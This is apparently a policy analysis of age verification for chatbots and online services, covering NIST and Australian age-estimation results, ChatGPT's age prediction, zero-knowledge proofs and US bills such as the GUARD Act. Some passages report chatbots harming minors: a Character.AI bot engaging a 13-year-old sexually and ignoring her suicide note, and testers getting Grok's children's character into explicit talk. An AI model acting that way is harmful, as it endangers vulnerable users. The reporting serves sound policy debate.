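The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) found that the best algorithm's average error on one set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. NIST adds algorithms as companies submit them. In the August 2025 update, average errors for people aged 18 to 24 in immigration office photographs ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

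An average error does not show how many minors get through. With a challenge age of 25, an algorithm from the company Regula had some of the best results, passing 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds. Of the 33 algorithms in the update, 15 passed more than 10% of 17-year-olds, although companies had already submitted newer versions of some of these.

Results also vary by sex and birthplace. An algorithm from Neurotechnology passed 6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. Its successor passed 10% of the boys born in West Africa, but 37% of those born in East Asia. Regula's algorithm varied much less among boys, from zero to 3%, but passed 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa. Most algorithms overestimated girls' ages more often than boys', which leaves girls with less protection.

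Some of the gaps have narrowed since. An algorithm from the company ROC, added to NIST's benchmark in February 2026, had average errors of 2.5 years for West African males and 2.9 for West African females, the lowest so far for either group, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This rate is hard to compare with the 2025 results, some of which were lower, probably because NIST averaged them over a different mix of people.

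In NIST's tests, Hanaoka and colleagues left out most ways of cheating, including make-up, disguises and repeated attempts, and many of their photographs came from offices with standard lighting. They also ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily for years. Even the most consistent algorithm's errors varied by about two years from photograph to photograph, and the algorithms usually overestimated his age. A 17-year-old who can keep retaking a selfie may eventually get an estimate high enough to pass.

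#### What the Australian trial measured

The Australian trial is more informative about younger teenagers because it tested many of them in schools. The table gives the percentage of people at each age whom the systems accepted as over 13 or over 16 when no challenge age was set.

| True age | Accepted as 13 or over | Accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
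| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |
| 18 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

With an age limit of 16, the systems let in nearly three quarters of 15-year-olds and turned away about one in seven 16-year-olds. The real performance was worse, because the results for 16 and over exclude two providers that did consistently badly. The trial's text gives lower rejection rates for 16- and 17-year-olds than its table does, without explanation.

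The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British certification body that ran the trial, says that people who expect facial estimation to enforce an exact age misunderstand it. It recommends a buffer, so a service with a minimum age of 16 might accept only people who look at least 19. This is sensible, but a 16-year-old who looks 16 then needs other proof, and according to the trial, younger users are less likely to have official ID. Rijo reports that Ofcom similarly considers current methods reasonably good at separating adults from under-18s, but thinks few can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

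Buffers work less well than the trial suggests. According to the trial, false positives for a limit of 18 approach zero once the estimated age reaches 21 or 22. In NIST's tests, this was true only of the best algorithms, since nearly half estimated the age of more than a tenth of 17-year-olds as 25 or older.

The trial found that age estimates were off by an average of 2.6 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.0 years for those with the darkest. The gap counted as acceptable in the trial, which used a rule that allows a 20% disparity. These averages don't show whether the larger error let more dark-skinned children in or kept more dark-skinned adults out. The trial also included too few First Nations people to support strong conclusions about them.

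The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* presented the trial's results as proof that age assurance is effective and practical. John Pane, chair of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the advisory board in August 2025 over the trial's preliminary report and press release. His group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* says the evidence contradicted some of the claims made for the technology. The results at ages 13 and 16 support Pane's side, but they show only that facial estimation needs a buffer and a second method, not that it is useless.

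### Age prediction in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the company's model estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from the general topics they discuss, the times of day they are active, how long they have had the account and the age they gave. These signals can be ambiguous, since someone who asks for help with algebra every weekday at four o'clock could be a teenager or a maths tutor.

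If OpenAI's model flags a user as possibly under 18, the company moves the account to a teen version of ChatGPT that limits content such as sexual or violent role play and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. Adults moved by mistake can keep using that version or prove their age to Persona with a selfie or an identity document, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images.

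OpenAI's age prediction requires no new data from users and is less intrusive than a document check in that respect, but it estimates their age from conversations that may be very private. Users who object can verify their age by showing Persona their face or ID, if OpenAI offers verification for their account, and OpenAI will then stop predicting. Because prediction stops on verified accounts, it will not detect a child who uses a parent's.

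The only publicly known error rate for OpenAI's age check is for minors. The system at times classified about 12% of them as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With around 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. These errors mattered more because OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they expected minors to get around the restrictions, and OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026.

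TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults who were stuck in ChatGPT's teen version and thought proving their age would invade their privacy. It is unclear how many adults this affected. OpenAI could miss fewer minors by treating more doubtful cases as under 18, but it would then misclassify more adults.

### How small error rates affect large numbers of adults

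Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 8% of whom are minors, and its age check wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors and misses 10% of minors. These error rates are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

Suppose a company has 80,000 users who are minors and 920,000 who are adults, and its age check misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The check misses 8,000 minors and flags 72,000 minors and 46,000 adults. The company therefore restricts or questions 118,000 people, about 39% of whom are adults. The share is this high because the company has more than eleven times as many adult users as minors.

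The share of adults is higher with measured rates for facial estimation. The next table applies NIST's August 2025 results for the Regula algorithm to the same million users.

| Challenge age | Minors who pass | Adults who need a second check | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1,680 | 63,480 | 45% |
| 25 | 240 | 115,920 | 59% |
| 28 | 80 | 174,800 | 69% |
| 31 | 80 | 234,600 | 75% |

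Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 stops 1,440 more minors and sends about 52,000 more adults to a second check. Raising it from 28 to 31 sends another 60,000 adults to a second check and makes no visible difference to the number of minors stopped, although NIST's rounding could hide a small difference. For this algorithm, a challenge age above 28 looks hard to justify.

These estimates probably understate the burden on adults. NIST's rates are for adult users spread evenly between 18 and 71, but a chatbot popular with students would have many more users in their early twenties. The figures for minors are based on honest users and good photographs, and give more weight to older teenagers.

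If every adult flagged at a challenge age of 25 sent an identity document, this service would collect about 116,000 documents, more than attackers may have obtained from Discord's contractor. Facial estimation still spares most adults from showing a document. OpenAI further reduces the number of documents collected by letting misclassified adults stay in the teen version, with its restrictions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

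A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For age checks, a trusted body such as a government agency confirms a person's birth date and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a website needs to check that the person is over 18, the phone computes a proof that it holds a valid credential with an early enough birth date. The website checks the proof against the agency's public key, which confirms that the person is over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. The website does not have to contact the agency, so the agency need not learn which sites the person visits. A well-designed system produces a different proof each time, so two websites cannot match their records by comparing proofs.

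A website that receives only a "yes" from an age check has no passport scan for attackers to steal. This is the best technical answer to EFF analyst Joe Mullin's claim that every form of age verification invades privacy. But some organisation still has to check the original document or record, so people without ID may be no better off. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, facial age estimates are too uncertain to support a lasting digital credential, so a selfie cannot replace the document or record.

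Privacy also conflicts with preventing fraud. An adult could lend an unlocked phone to a child, or use one credential to produce proofs for hundreds of strangers. If nobody can link the proofs to each other, this misuse is hard to detect. The issuer could tie the credential to one phone or require a fingerprint for each use, but neither measure stops an adult who is willing to help.

An age-verification app can be insecure even when the mathematics behind it is sound. In 2026, security researchers reported flaws in an app the European Union developed to let people prove they are old enough without disclosing who they are. Such flaws are usually easier to fix than a weakness in the mathematics, but users have to trust both.

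Alexis Hancock, EFF's director of engineering, would prefer zero-knowledge proofs to the alternatives but told Transformer that "there's no governance" of what the company receiving the proof does afterwards. If a user fails an over-18 check one week and passes it the next, the company knows their date of birth to within a week, even though it has received only a "no" and a "yes". It can combine that with an account name, an internet address and anything else it has recorded. A single proof conceals the birth date, but only a rule or a technical limit on record-keeping can stop a company from comparing several.

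Some companies have a reason to keep the age data they collect. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) argues that smaller chatbot companies may want to sell ads based on this data, since they have less money and attract less scrutiny than OpenAI. Character.AI's terms at the time allowed it to share users' information with advertising partners.

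Legislators can address Hancock's objection by limiting what companies may store and requiring audits. New York's attorney general has released rules that require annual audits of age-verification tools, including how they manage data. Transformer notes that other age-check laws either do not forbid misuse of the data or define misuse poorly. Mullin is right that every method reveals something, but a "yes" that the company deletes is much less intrusive than a stored passport scan. Rejecting all age checks gives companies little reason to choose the less invasive method.

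### VPNs and sites that ignore the rules

Users can avoid taking some age checks. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's internet traffic through a server elsewhere, so a website may treat a visitor in Britain as if they were in a country with no age-check law. Users can also switch to a site that ignores the law.

After governments introduced age checks for pornography, some users turned to VPNs and others to sites that did not comply. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) describes research showing both responses in Louisiana and other US states. In Britain, Ofcom began enforcing its rules in July 2025, and non-compliant sites gained many British visitors over the following month. Proton VPN reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% when the rules took effect.

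That percentage is weak evidence about children, because it covers a short surge at one company and many of the new customers were probably adults who did not want to hand over a selfie or a document. The visitor numbers also don't show how many children stopped looking for pornography because the easiest sites had become harder to enter. To measure the effect on children, researchers would need to follow the same group before and after the rules and track their use of VPNs and smaller sites.

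Children who avoid an age check by moving to a site that ignores the law may be worse off than those who use a VPN to reach the original site, with whatever moderation it has. Sites that ignore age-check laws may ignore other rules too, and Tech Policy Press warns that some minors may have found more extreme material there than they would have seen otherwise.

A VPN is less useful for avoiding age checks when a company applies them everywhere. OpenAI has introduced age prediction worldwide, so a teenager in Ohio gains little by appearing to be in Brazil. The teenager can still switch to a chatbot with no age checks or run an open-weight model at home.

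## The GUARD Act and other ways to protect minors from chatbots

The GUARD Act would require companies to verify the age of everyone who uses an AI companion and to bar anyone under 18. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, Katie Britt and three other senators. Critics complained that it would put age checks on almost every chatbot, and Hawley rewrote it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the new text 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The bill had 20 sponsors when it left the committee, including Mike Lee, one of the three senators who voted against KOSA in 2024.

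### What a company would have to do

The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines a chatbot broadly as any online service or app that accepts open-ended input and generates replies that nobody has fully written in advance. It exempts a service that both gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose.

The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. The chatbot must also show lasting affection, take part in conversations where the user discloses emotions, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

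Users would need an account to use a companion. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account and restore it only after verifying that the user was an adult. New users would go through the same check before starting. Companies would have to repeat the check periodically, though the bill sets no interval.

A company could accept a government ID or another ID backed by authentic documents. It could also rely on age information from a bank, a device's operating system or an app store, if that information originally came from verified ID. Apple's signal, which starts from a typed birth date, would not meet that condition. The bill also allows any other "commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether a user is an adult. A zero-knowledge proof or facial age estimation with a high challenge age might qualify,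 but the bill names neither. A typed birth date is not enough on its own, and a company cannot assume that a user is an adult just because they share a device or internet address with one.

The company could hire a contractor to run the checks but would remain responsible for any violation. Both could collect only the data they needed to verify that a user is an adult or to comply with the law. They could keep it only as long as reasonably necessary for those purposes, and could not sell or share it. These limits partly answer the complaint that age-check laws fail to forbid misuse of the data, but the wording has gaps. A company might argue that it needs to keep a passport scan until the next periodic check. The ban on sharing also does not explicitly exempt a contractor that reports its result to the chatbot company, although the sponsors presumably mean to allow that.

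If the check finds that a user is a minor, the company must block the user's access to its companions. A parent cannot consent on the child's behalf, and the bill gives adults no right to appeal if the check misclassifies them as minors.

The bill requires every chatbot, not only companions, to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI, and bars chatbots from posing as doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals. It also creates two federal crimes. One is offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. The other is offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors into suicide, self-harm or violence. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew of the problem or recklessly disregarded it. Each offence carries a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison term.

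The US attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the rules on accounts, age checks and disclosure. State attorneys general could only ask a court to order a company to comply. Both sides have overstated the states' role. EFF writes that state officials would help enforce the fines, while The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns to regulate large technology companies, believes state attorneys general could bring criminal cases.

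States could keep enforcing any chatbot law that protects users at least as well as the GUARD Act does. That should reassure groups that oppose preemption, but comparing two laws may be difficult. If a state let teenagers use companion chatbots that had passed an independent safety test, a court would have to decide whether the test protects them as well as the bill's ban, and the bill offers no method for comparing the two.

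### What changed after October 2025

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), as Hawley first introduced it, required an account and an age check for every chatbot, not just companion chatbots. EFF's main complaint was that people would have to prove their age to use a search engine or get help with algebra. The committee's text largely removes that problem, and EFF has acknowledged the improvement.

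| | October 2025 | Committee text, 2026 | Effect on the critics' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only | Removes the requirement for most search and homework tools |
| AI companion | Gives human-like replies and encourages or facilitates simulated emotional interaction | Simulates a relationship or emotional interaction, and shows affection, responds to emotional disclosures or keeps up a persona | Politeness alone no longer makes a chatbot a companion |
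| Accepted methods | Government ID or another reliable method | Adds bank, device and app-store information based on ID | Helps some people who do not want to upload a document |
| Companies using several methods | Every user must go through all of them | No such rule | Lets a company ask only doubtful cases for ID |
| AI disclosure | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start | Fewer interruptions |
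| Encouraging self-harm | A crime whatever the user's age | A crime only if the user is a minor | Narrower criminal liability |
| Attorney general's regulations | Any that are necessary | Cannot add duties that the law does not authorise | Less room for later expansion |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 | Makes the critics' objection stronger |

The rule about companies that use several age-verification methods attracted little attention, but it mattered a great deal for privacy. Under the October text, a company that used facial estimation with ID as a fallback would have had to scan every user's face and also check their ID.

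The sponsors gave up some protection for adults. The October version made it a crime for a company to recklessly offer a chatbot that encouraged suicide, regardless of the user's age. In the committee's version, that crime no longer covers chatbots offered to adults, including the 20-year-olds Matthew Raine worried about, who must rely on other laws.

It also drops the words "design" and "develop" from its descriptions of the crimes and covers only companies that make a chatbot publicly available. The October text made it a crime to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of soliciting minors sexually, whereas the new text applies only if the chatbot actually engages them sexually or shows them erotic material. These changes make companies less likely to be prosecuted for something their product might have done.

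The new limit on regulations should reassure critics of the EARN IT Act, who feared what an attorney general might write into a list of best practices. But it makes the bill less useful to AI safety groups, because the attorney general could not use the GUARD Act to regulate how companies develop AI in general and would need another law to address dangerous capabilities.

### A homework assistant and a role-play character

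Under the October text, a company would have had to verify a 15-year-old's age before its general-purpose assistant could help with algebra. EFF also warned that a remark such as "good question" might make the assistant count as a companion, in which case the company would have had to lock the student out.

Under the committee's text, the assistant still counts as a chatbot because it can discuss almost anything. It would have to disclose that it is an AI, and the company could face prosecution if the assistant encouraged the student to self-harm. But a friendly tone would not make it a companion, so the company would not have to check the student's age.

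If the student writes one night that she is failing every subject and feels worthless, though, she has made an emotional disclosure. If the assistant comforts her, whether it counts as a companion may depend on how the bill's phrase "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" is read. One conversation is probably not enough if "sustained" also describes the emotional interaction, but it could be if "sustained" describes only the relationship. The company might then have to verify the ages of all its users, because the definition applies to the chatbot rather than to individual conversations.

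A nervous company could avoid this by programming the assistant to change the subject whenever a user mentions feelings. That might be worse for the student than a kind reply and a helpline number.

A role-play character is an easier case. A chatbot might play a pirate captain who remembers previous voyages and tells a 15-year-old user how much he has missed her. The captain has a persona, presents himself as a fictional character and simulates a continuing relationship, so the company would have to freeze her account until she turned 18, even if her parents thought the stories were harmless. The bill would probably also forbid EFF's example of an AI storyteller that a parent on military deployment sets up for a young child.

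Some characters are harder to classify. The narrator of a one-off murder mystery may have a distinctive persona but no relationship with the player. A video game shopkeeper who can discuss only swords and potions may not count as a chatbot.

The ban applies when the age check identifies a minor. If the 15-year-old gets past a reasonable check with her mother's credit card, the company has probably not violated the ban. But it could still commit a crime if the pirate engages her in sexual role play and the company has recklessly ignored the danger. Companies therefore have a reason to look for minors among users who have passed the check.

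It also gives them a reason to estimate ages on ordinary chatbots, where the bill requires no age check. A company with millions of teenage users can hardly claim it didn't know minors were using its product. As with KOSA, the threat of liability may lead companies to check ages more than the bill requires.

### The case for keeping minors out

Supporters usually start with the cases of particular children. In *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation describes Juliana, a 13-year-old who talked to several characters on Character.AI. According to the center, the conversations became extremely sexual, and when she told a chatbot that she was going to write a suicide note, it neither discouraged her nor referred her to emergency services. She died by suicide soon afterwards. Her family is suing the company.

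The center argues that such failures follow from the purpose of companion chatbots. If a company wants more engagement, it benefits when a child prefers the chatbot to friends and family, and a chatbot that affirms everything may affirm suicidal thoughts. The center's staff also tested Good Rudi, a character in the chatbot Grok that is supposed to be suitable for children, and got it to take part in sexually explicit conversations. If companies cannot make even a children's character safe, there is a good case for keeping children away from companion chatbots until they can.

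The Tech Oversight Project says more than 60 organisations support the bill. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, from Senator Hawley's office, lists the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network among the supporters. The Tech Oversight Project also points out that Character.AI already restricts minors' access to its companions, which suggests a ban is commercially possible. A law would also stop a less careful competitor from picking up the teenagers Character.AI turns away.

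*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, records that parents watched the committee vote. They respond to the criticism that the bill goes too far by saying that it has taken too long. *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026), from the National Parents Union, cites a letter from 33 state attorneys general and the organisation's own polling, in which parents of both parties wanted federal action. The polling is better evidence that parents are impatient for action than that they support an ID check.

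Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that Hawley called the bill "very modest" and told colleagues that the sponsors had considered going further. Senator Chris Coons, another sponsor, argued that Congress had been slow to regulate social media and had even less time to regulate AI.

The deaths show that chatbots can fail terribly when a child is in danger, but not how often this happens or how many children a ban would protect. They also make it harder to define a companion. Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. The ban would have covered ChatGPT only if a court broadly interpreted the words about emotional disclosures. A narrower interpretation would exempt homework assistants, but also the product that Raine's parents blame.

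### Objections from EFF and other critics

EFF's privacy objection still applies to the rewritten bill, because all four methods it names depend on a verified identity document, even when a bank or an app store passes on the result. Commenting on the October version, EFF argued that periodic checks would force companies to either keep sensitive data or collect it again. It also said that activists, undocumented immigrants and survivors of abuse often avoid services that ask who they are. Some people talk to a companion chatbot because they do not want anyone to know about the conversation.

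Supporters can reply that the bill limits what companies may keep and that a "commercially reasonable method" need not reveal anyone's name. That is a good answer if companies offer such a method, but the bill lets them offer passport scans and nothing else. Congress could meet much of the objection by requiring companies to offer at least one anonymous option and to delete the evidence as soon as they have a result.

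Critics also object that parents get no choice. The same rule covers a seven-year-old and a 17-year-old, and parents who think a companion would help an isolated teenager practise conversation cannot allow it. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, adds that chatbots can offer support when no adult is available. It cites research in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice.

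Hawley replies that companies could still offer minors age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure. Supporters can also point to Jane Doe, whose son got past his family's parental controls. Parents can't make much use of a right to consent if they don't know what the product does. But Doe's experience shows only that parental controls can fail, which doesn't make every parent's decision to allow a chatbot wrong. The evidence on benefits is also thin, and ITIF itself asks Congress to fund studies of how companions affect children.

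EFF also argues that vague definitions and large fines will lead companies to block more than the law requires. It worries that a customer-service chatbot might count as a companion if it sympathises with an angry customer. The bill entirely exempts chatbots that can discuss only orders and refunds, which weakens this example. However, many customer-service chatbots run on general-purpose models, and customers sometimes get them to write poetry, so a company could not safely claim this exemption for them.

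The size of the fines makes these doubts more serious. If each unverified account counted as a violation, a small developer with 1,000 such accounts could face penalties of up to $250 million. A court is unlikely to impose that on a tiny company, but its lawyer would still have to warn it of the risk. The attorney general could clarify the definitions by regulation, but nothing requires this before the law takes effect.

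Definitions can also be too narrow. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot laws so that some of their main products are exempt. Hawley told Fox News that the industry had lobbied against the GUARD Act until the last minute. Legislators therefore have reason to distrust a company that complains about vague terms. But civil-liberties groups make the same complaint for different reasons, and the homework example shows that it has some merit.

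### Whether the Paxton ruling extends to chatbots

If Congress passes the GUARD Act, someone will almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment. The most important precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in June 2025 to uphold a Texas age-verification law. The law covers commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors.

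Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it. He reasoned that this power includes requiring proof of age, because states could not otherwise enforce the restriction. The majority treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

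Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law made it harder for adults to reach lawful speech on account of its content. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means that would work.

The ruling most strongly supports the GUARD Act's provisions on sexual material. If a state may require a pornography site to check ages, Congress can argue that it may require the same of a chatbot that produces pornography. The comparison is not exact, because the bill's description of sexual material may cover more than what is obscene for minors.

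It is less clear that *Paxton* supports a ban on companions. A companion like the pirate captain may never mention sex, and children have a First Amendment right to hear most stories. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that the government has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. A challenger would argue that a conversation with a fictional friend is more like a video game than like pornography.

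Social media cases support the same conclusion. In August 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Mississippi to enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent on social media while a lawsuit continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, so he evidently did not think *Paxton* had settled the matter for services that mostly carry lawful speech.

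The government's best argument may be that the GUARD Act regulates a product's design and not its ideas. The ban would apply whether a companion flattered a child about football or politics, because Congress objects to the simulated attachment. A court that accepted this argument might apply intermediate scrutiny. But a challenger would say the Act regulates content, because its definition of a companion depends partly on what the chatbot expresses, such as affection, and on whether it presents itself as a fictional character.

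Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage. Even if a chatbot has no rights, its users may have a right to receive its output, and its maker may have a right to publish it.

The bill's drafters seem to expect a court challenge. Its findings describe protecting children from AI companions as a "compelling governmental interest", a term from the strict scrutiny test, though courts need not accept that finding. The committee also added a severability clause, so the rest of the law would survive if a court struck down one part. The companion ban looks most at risk, and the disclosure rules and criminal provisions could remain without it.

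### Bills that rely less on proof of age

Some protections don't require an age check. A chatbot can respond safely to a suicidal user without knowing whether the user is 15 or 50.

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, mostly works this way. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to crisis services. According to ITIF, they must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they made these referrals. Extra rules apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Nobody has to show ID, and as with the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the extra rules don't cover a child who never reveals an age. Several child-safety supporters, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their backing before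 the final vote because they thought late amendments had weakened the bill too much.

The People-First Model Chatbot Bill, from EPIC, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America, goes further in protecting all users, since its liability rules would let injured adults sue on the same basis as injured children. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) explains that companies would also need adults' consent before training models on their chats. Only the outright ban on training with minors' chats would require companies to have some idea of a user's age. More than 70 organisations, including a nurses' union, endorsed the bill at its launch.

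Unlike a ban, liability prevents injuries only if companies fear lawsuits enough to change their products. Otherwise, it only compensates families afterward. According to ITIF, Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal liability bill in July 2026. The title of Foushee's announcement also mentions safety assessments, which could catch some problems earlier.

The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relies on parental consent. According to ITIF, the bill provides for family accounts for children under 13, with limits on time and on how much the chatbot remembers. Parents could change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. The bill would also ban targeted advertising and order research on how chatbots affect children's social development. Statements collected by the Senate Commerce Committee praise consent and protective default settings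 and do not mention ID checks.

The bill still depends on companies knowing which users are children. If a company accepts whatever birth date the user enters, a 12-year-old can claim to be 30 and avoid the consent screen, but if it verifies ages, adults have to prove theirs too. The HSA Coalition concedes in its endorsement of the bill that family accounts depend on parents' vigilance.

Privacy within the family is another difficulty. ITIF objects that the CHATBOT Act would have companies collect logs of children's conversations, which could expose a teenager who asks about sexuality or trouble at home. EFF criticises the GUARD Act for giving parents no choice, and the CHATBOT Act for prescribing how they must exercise it (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). These positions are compatible, but they leave Congress with few ways to write a rule specifically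 for children that EFF would accept.

Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a federal framework that would require chatbot providers to prioritize safety, privacy and parental control. Curtis is concerned that children rely on chatbots for emotional support. Whether providers would need proof of age depends on which duties apply only to children. A provider could remove manipulative features for everyone without checking ages, but it would need to know that an account belonged to a child before giving parents control of it.

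Senator Jon Husted has moved away from strict checks. His original CHAT Act would have required a parent to register a minor's companion account. The new version, introduced with Senator Andy Kim in July, would let users report their own age, according to ITIF, and then require a parent's contact details and protective settings for minors. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would also prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. The bill would intrude much less on adults' privacy than the GUARD Act, but children could evade it much more easily.

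ITIF would prefer a "child flag", a setting that parents switch on once for a device and that apps must respect. Adults would not have to prove their age. The flag would work well for families that set up a child's phone carefully, but it would do little for other families.

| Measure | How the company learns who is a minor | Main protection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Verifies every companion user | Ban on companions for under-18s | Awaiting a Senate vote; House companion bill introduced in April |
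| CHATBOT Act | Must identify children before asking for consent; supporters do not mention ID | Parental consent and default limits | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee in August |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Depends on which duties apply only to children | Duties on providers and tools for parents | Introduced in the Senate in June |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Asks the user | Protective settings and parental contact | Introduced in the Senate in July |
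| SB 243 | Extra duties if it knows the user is a minor | Crisis procedures and reminders | California law, in force since January |
| People-First bill | Needed mainly for the ban on training with minors' chats | Liability and limits on data use | Introduced in the US House and several states |

Some of these bills are compatible. Foushee leads both the federal People-First bill and the House version of the GUARD Act, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation has endorsed both bills and the CHATBOT Act. A legislator could ban companion chatbots for minors and also make companies liable for injuries to adults. It is harder to decide whether the ban justifies requiring ID checks for every user.

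### Where AI safety groups stand

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the CHATBOT Act, praising its tools for parents, its limits on risky design features and its research programme. Sunny Gandhi of Encode called the bill a smart, bipartisan step. Neither discussed age verification in their statements. The groups can support the bill without supporting ID checks, but they may have to defend such checks if companies adopt them to comply.

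Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the People-First bill for treating chatbots as products and setting clear liability standards. That approach suits an AI safety group better than an age limit does, because liability for injuries gives a company a reason to test its model for all users.

AI safety groups' positions on the GUARD Act are less clear. The Tech Oversight Project says the bill's coalition consists of children's safety, survivor-led, civil-society and watchdog groups, some of which may also work on AI safety. If no AI safety group has prominently endorsed the bill, that would not mean these groups oppose it, and the same is true of SB 243 and the SAFE KIDS Act.

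### What Congress could still pass this year

The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the GUARD Act by early December 2026. Like the other federal bills, it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. The best remaining opportunity may be the defence bill, which Congress normally passes every year and to which members attach unrelated measures.

Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that a Senate amendment to the defence bill includes a measure by Hawley and Richard Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated their abuse. The two senators have also proposed to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. Mollenkamp's report does not mention the GUARD Act. If the GUARD Act expires, its sponsors will have to reintroduce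 it without Durbin, who retires in January.

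## Scanning private messages and monitoring chatbot conversations

Even a perfect age check would not stop one adult from sending CSAM to another, or from persuading a child to send a nude photograph. To detect either, a company has to examine what its users send. Large platforms have scanned the messages they can read for years, and chatbot companies now examine conversations in much the same way.

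### How services find abuse

Most detection of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) starts with hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and the kinds used for photographs change little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, keeps a list of hashes of known CSAM. When a user uploads a photograph, the service calculates its hash and compares it with the list, so nobody has to look at the photograph unless there is a match. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts check each image or video at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025 the center was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

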